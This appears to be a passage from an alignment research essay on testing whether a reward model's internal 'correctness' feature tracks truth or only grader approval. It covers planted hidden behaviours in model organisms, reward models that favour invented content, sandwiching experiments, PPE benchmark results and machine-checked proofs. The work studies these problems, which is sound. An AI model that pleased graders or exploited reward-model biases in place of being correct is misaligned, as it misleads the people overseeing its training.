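A learned goal develops during a long training run with many different examples, while researchers usually plant a goal with brief training on one theme. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

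The researchers then tried to identify the behaviours with several interpretability methods. One was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

| How the model got the behaviour | Behaviour identified with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Examples blended into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
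| Imitating the answers of another model with the behaviour | 16.3% |

The second row is probably closest to how a goal would arise in practice, and it has the lowest success rate. This suggests that success on a planted model can overstate how easily researchers would recognize the same behaviour in an ordinary one. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is much simpler than a disposition to please graders. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because the autoencoders gave so little useful signal.

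Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the training often damages the model. In one published collection, models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car kept only 85.7 percent of the original model's score for conversation. They also examined 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection with the *logit lens*, which translates activations from a middle layer into words. The planted behaviour showed up more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A failed search in a damaged model may therefore be weak evidence about an undamaged one.

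Some reward-model biases arise without anyone planting them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model repeatedly propose and refine descriptions of what a reward model wrongly favours. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often preferred answers with redundant spaces and answers with invented content. Anyone can check an answer for redundant spaces, but checking for invented content requires knowing the facts or looking them up.

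### Experts who check the graders

In a *sandwiching* experiment, people with little expertise supervise a model and experts judge the result. The name refers to the model knowing more about the task than the non-experts but less than the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the purpose as measuring the gap between how well non-experts and experts can supervise. If a form of assistance closes the gap, it might also help experts supervise models that know more than they do.

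Researchers could use the same design to test feature names. They could train a reward model on the non-experts' verdicts, then check whether a supposed correctness feature follows the experts' corrections where the two groups disagree.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured how much better-informed verdicts improve a reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), although benchmarks took the place of experts in judging the results. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of preference data under different conditions:

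| Labels used for training | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | |
| Plus labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus labels from annotators who also saw guidelines for each example | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Plus labels from annotators who also used search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full procedure required annotators to look up factual claims and to have code run before judging it. It improved the reward model eight times as much as unaided labelling did. That figure is based on an average that includes benchmarks of human preference, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from correctness.

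Help from a language model doesn't always make people better judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which some participants followed a special procedure for questioning a language model's answers and others simply consulted the model. The procedures brought no overall advantage. In the second study, one reason may be that a language model wrote research advice for participants, much of which experts considered unhelpful.

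Whether a person or a model is the better grader can also depend on the question. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ten groups of people judging factual accuracy, one unassisted and nine with various kinds of AI assistance. The study planned 256 hours of rating for each group. The model was more accurate than any group of people where it was confident, and people were more accurate where it wasn't.

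Even rare expert errors matter in this design, because the test uses only answers on which experts and graders disagree. Suppose graders judge about 90 percent of 1,000 answers correctly and experts about 98 percent, their errors are independent, and each answer is marked either right or wrong. They will disagree on about 116 answers. The grader is wrong on 98 of these and the expert on 18, so a perfect correctness feature would match the expert on only 84 percent of them. If graders are right 98 percent of the time and experts 99 percent, a third of the disagreements will be expert errors. The researcher should therefore have a second expert check the disagreements, even if the first is very reliable.

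People can give the same answer very different ratings for correctness. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, analysed HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each answer from 0 to 4. Their correctness ratings differed by at least two points on 42.0 percent of the answers, nearly as often as their helpfulness ratings (43.5 percent). On 24 percent of the answers, some people rated correctness low and others rated it high. Huo and colleagues took the labels for their correctness probes from an earlier dataset in the same series.

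Sandwiching therefore moves the horizon only as far as the experts' own.

### Answers that a program can mark

For some tasks, a program can replace the expert. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) uses such tasks in its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which tests reward models on correctness and human preference separately.

The preference part contains 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote. The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following exact instructions. A language model answered each prompt 32 times, and a program marked the answers by running tests on code or comparing the final answer with a key. In both parts, the reward model has to give the better of two answers a higher score, so guessing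 is right 50 percent of the time.

Frick and colleagues found that the best reward model in their study, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with the voters 67 percent of the time and picked the correct answer 69 percent of the time. A baseline that always prefers the longer answer picked the correct one in 46 percent of pairs overall and in only 31 percent of the programming pairs. Scores have risen since:

| Model | Human preference | Verified correctness |
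|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge the answers | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model (2025) | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| DRM-Multi-8B (2026) | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The last row comes from Wang, He and colleagues, and the other rows come from Liu and colleagues. In September 2026, the Skywork model in the fourth row still had the highest scores in Wang, He and colleagues' comparison, which left out the best Skywork model.

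That best model is more accurate on correctness than on preference, but this doesn't show that it tracks correctness more closely than approval. People disagree about which answer is better, which limits preference accuracy, while a program's marks contain no such disagreement. If 80 percent of voters prefer one answer and 20 percent the other, even a perfect prediction of the majority will match a randomly chosen voter only 80 percent of the time. Wang, He and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63 percent between annotators of HH-RLHF.

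Frick and colleagues also trained nine language models, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on human preference predicted these votes better than its accuracy on correctness did. The researchers explain that the two don't necessarily align. A developer who chooses reward models by how much people like the resulting language models will therefore select mainly for approval.

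### Good rankings and bad choices

High accuracy on pairs can hide a serious fault. Developers often have a reward model choose the best of many answers, so errors at the top of its ranking matter most. Suppose that for each question, 16 of 32 answers are right and 16 are wrong. The reward model gives one wrong answer the highest score and ranks the other 15 wrong ones below every right one. The right answer scores higher in 15 of every 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, an AUROC of 0.94, but the model chooses a wrong answer every time.

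*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) looked at such choices in the PPE data. It tested 14 scoring methods, including a preference for length, on the five kinds of task, and compared each with a rule that ignores the content and always picks the answer with the same number, such as the seventh. The numbering is arbitrary, so this rule is a blind guess, although the paper used whichever number worked best. In 30 of the 70 comparisons, the scoring method did worse than the rule.

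A supposed correctness feature could have the same fault. Researchers should therefore check the answers with the highest feature values as well as the AUROC, especially if a developer plans to train a language model to raise the feature's value, because training would push the model towards whatever wrong answers score highest on the feature.

### What tests and forecasts leave open

A program that fails a correctly written test is certainly wrong, but passing doesn't prove that a program is correct. For example, if a program should double a number and the tests try only 0 and 2, a program that squares the number will pass, because it also gives 0 and 4. Answer keys have a similar weakness, since a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Frick and colleagues left out most prompts that a language model answered correctly less than 10 percent of the time, partly to avoid rewarding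 lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

With forecasts, the label comes from later events. A researcher can record a feature's values and the graders' verdicts on predictions about next year's harvest, then wait for the harvest itself, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. The reward model must have finished training before the outcome was known, because a later model's training data might include the outcome. Someone also has to define in advance what counts as a good harvest.

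A single outcome is a poor label for the quality of a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and one answer gives it 70 percent while another gives it 40 percent. Three times in ten the event won't happen, and the worse forecast will look better. A feature that always recognized the better forecast would therefore agree with the outcome-based label only 70 percent of the time in this example, so the researcher needs many forecasts on separate questions. But outcomes can label forecasts on questions that no expert could judge.

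### Proofs too long to read

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof is elegant, long or convincing. If the kernel accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms.

Correctness labels now exist for arguments that no one could check alone. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees were 99 percent certain that it was right but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal version, which computers finished checking in 2014.

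Writing a formal version of a published argument can also expose errors in it. These errors are valuable test cases because specialists had accepted the arguments as correct, so their approval and actual correctness disagree. A researcher could compare a supposed correctness feature's values on the published passage and a corrected one. If the feature were reliably higher on the corrections, "approval by specialists" would be a poor name for it. The test needs corrections that the reward model did not see in training, and should also include changes that only improve the style.

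Rejection by the kernel is less informative than acceptance, because the theorem may be false, the argument may have a gap, or the author may have left out a step that is obvious to a human reader. A reliable "wrong" label requires a formal proof that the theorem is false or a specific step that someone has shown to be false.

### Reading the statement

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writing it in a formal language mistakenly defines a prime as any whole number greater than 1. The statement then has a very short proof, n = 2 + (n − 2), because both parts are greater than 1 whenever n is an even number greater than 2. The kernel would accept this proof because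 it is valid, even though the statement it proves is wrongly labeled "Goldbach's conjecture".

This is also a naming problem, but a much smaller one than judging the proof. The reader only has to check the statement and the definitions it depends on. For Goldbach's conjecture, that is a few lines. The Kepler conjecture takes a little more work, because its statement has to define how densely balls fill an infinite space. Readers can also test definitions on easy cases. The faulty definition of a prime, for instance, would count 4 as prime.

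If the reward model reads ordinary prose, someone has to confirm that the prose makes the same argument as the formal proof, because the kernel checks only the formal proof. If the formal proof repairs a gap in the prose, the prose may still be wrong even though the kernel accepts the proof. A researcher can avoid this problem by giving the reward model the formal proof, but then the test shows only how the feature behaves on formal text.

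For claims that can be proved formally, machine checking lets people label proofs far beyond what they could check themselves. In the circularity argument, verdicts come from people or from tools that people have built and checked, and this is still true of the kernel, the small program that checks the proof. But people only have to read the statement, its definitions and the kernel, instead of following the whole proof. If a feature recognizes valid proofs too long for anyone to follow, even "what the best-informed human could work out" is a less plausible name for it.

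### From checkable questions to the rest

Most questions that people ask a language model have no test, outcome or formal proof. The case for trusting a feature on those questions is that a network might use one general representation of correctness for everything. The PPE results give reasons for doubt, because reward models' accuracy varies widely even among tasks that programs can mark:

| Reward model | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
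|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 74% | 55% |
| internLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 44% | 55% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 49% | 57% |

internLM2-7B-Reward did worse than guessing at recognizing correct programs, though its results on mathematics might have suggested it could recognize them. These figures describe the model's overall score, and a feature inside the network might carry over better than the score does. Research on transfer from easy questions to hard ones gives some hope, but the hard questions in those experiments also had answer keys.

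The way developers collect labels could itself produce a feature that works only where a check exists. Liu and colleagues' annotators had code run before they judged it, but no tool can settle whether an essay is persuasive. A network trained on both kinds of label could fit them by tracking correctness on programs and approval on essays. Let k be 1 for a question that looks checkable and 0 for one that doesn't, c the correctness of the answer and a its predicted approval. The feature's value would be:

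v = k × c + (1 − k) × a

On every ordinary programming or mathematics problem, k is 1 and v equals c. The feature would pass any number of machine-checked tests, but on essays it would still measure only approval.

A researcher could test a candidate "correctness" feature by placing checkable claims in text that doesn't look checkable. Suppose an essay on a town's budget says that spending rose from 40 to 50 million, "an increase of 20 percent". The correct figure is 25 percent, but many readers wouldn't calculate it. A feature that tracks correctness in both essays and mathematics exercises should be lower for the version with the error than for the corrected one. If it drops in only one of them, it doesn't treat the two kinds of text alike. The same method works for dates, quotations and references to sources. It can't be used for the essay's main conclusion, that the town spent the money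 unwisely, because no calculation or record settles that.
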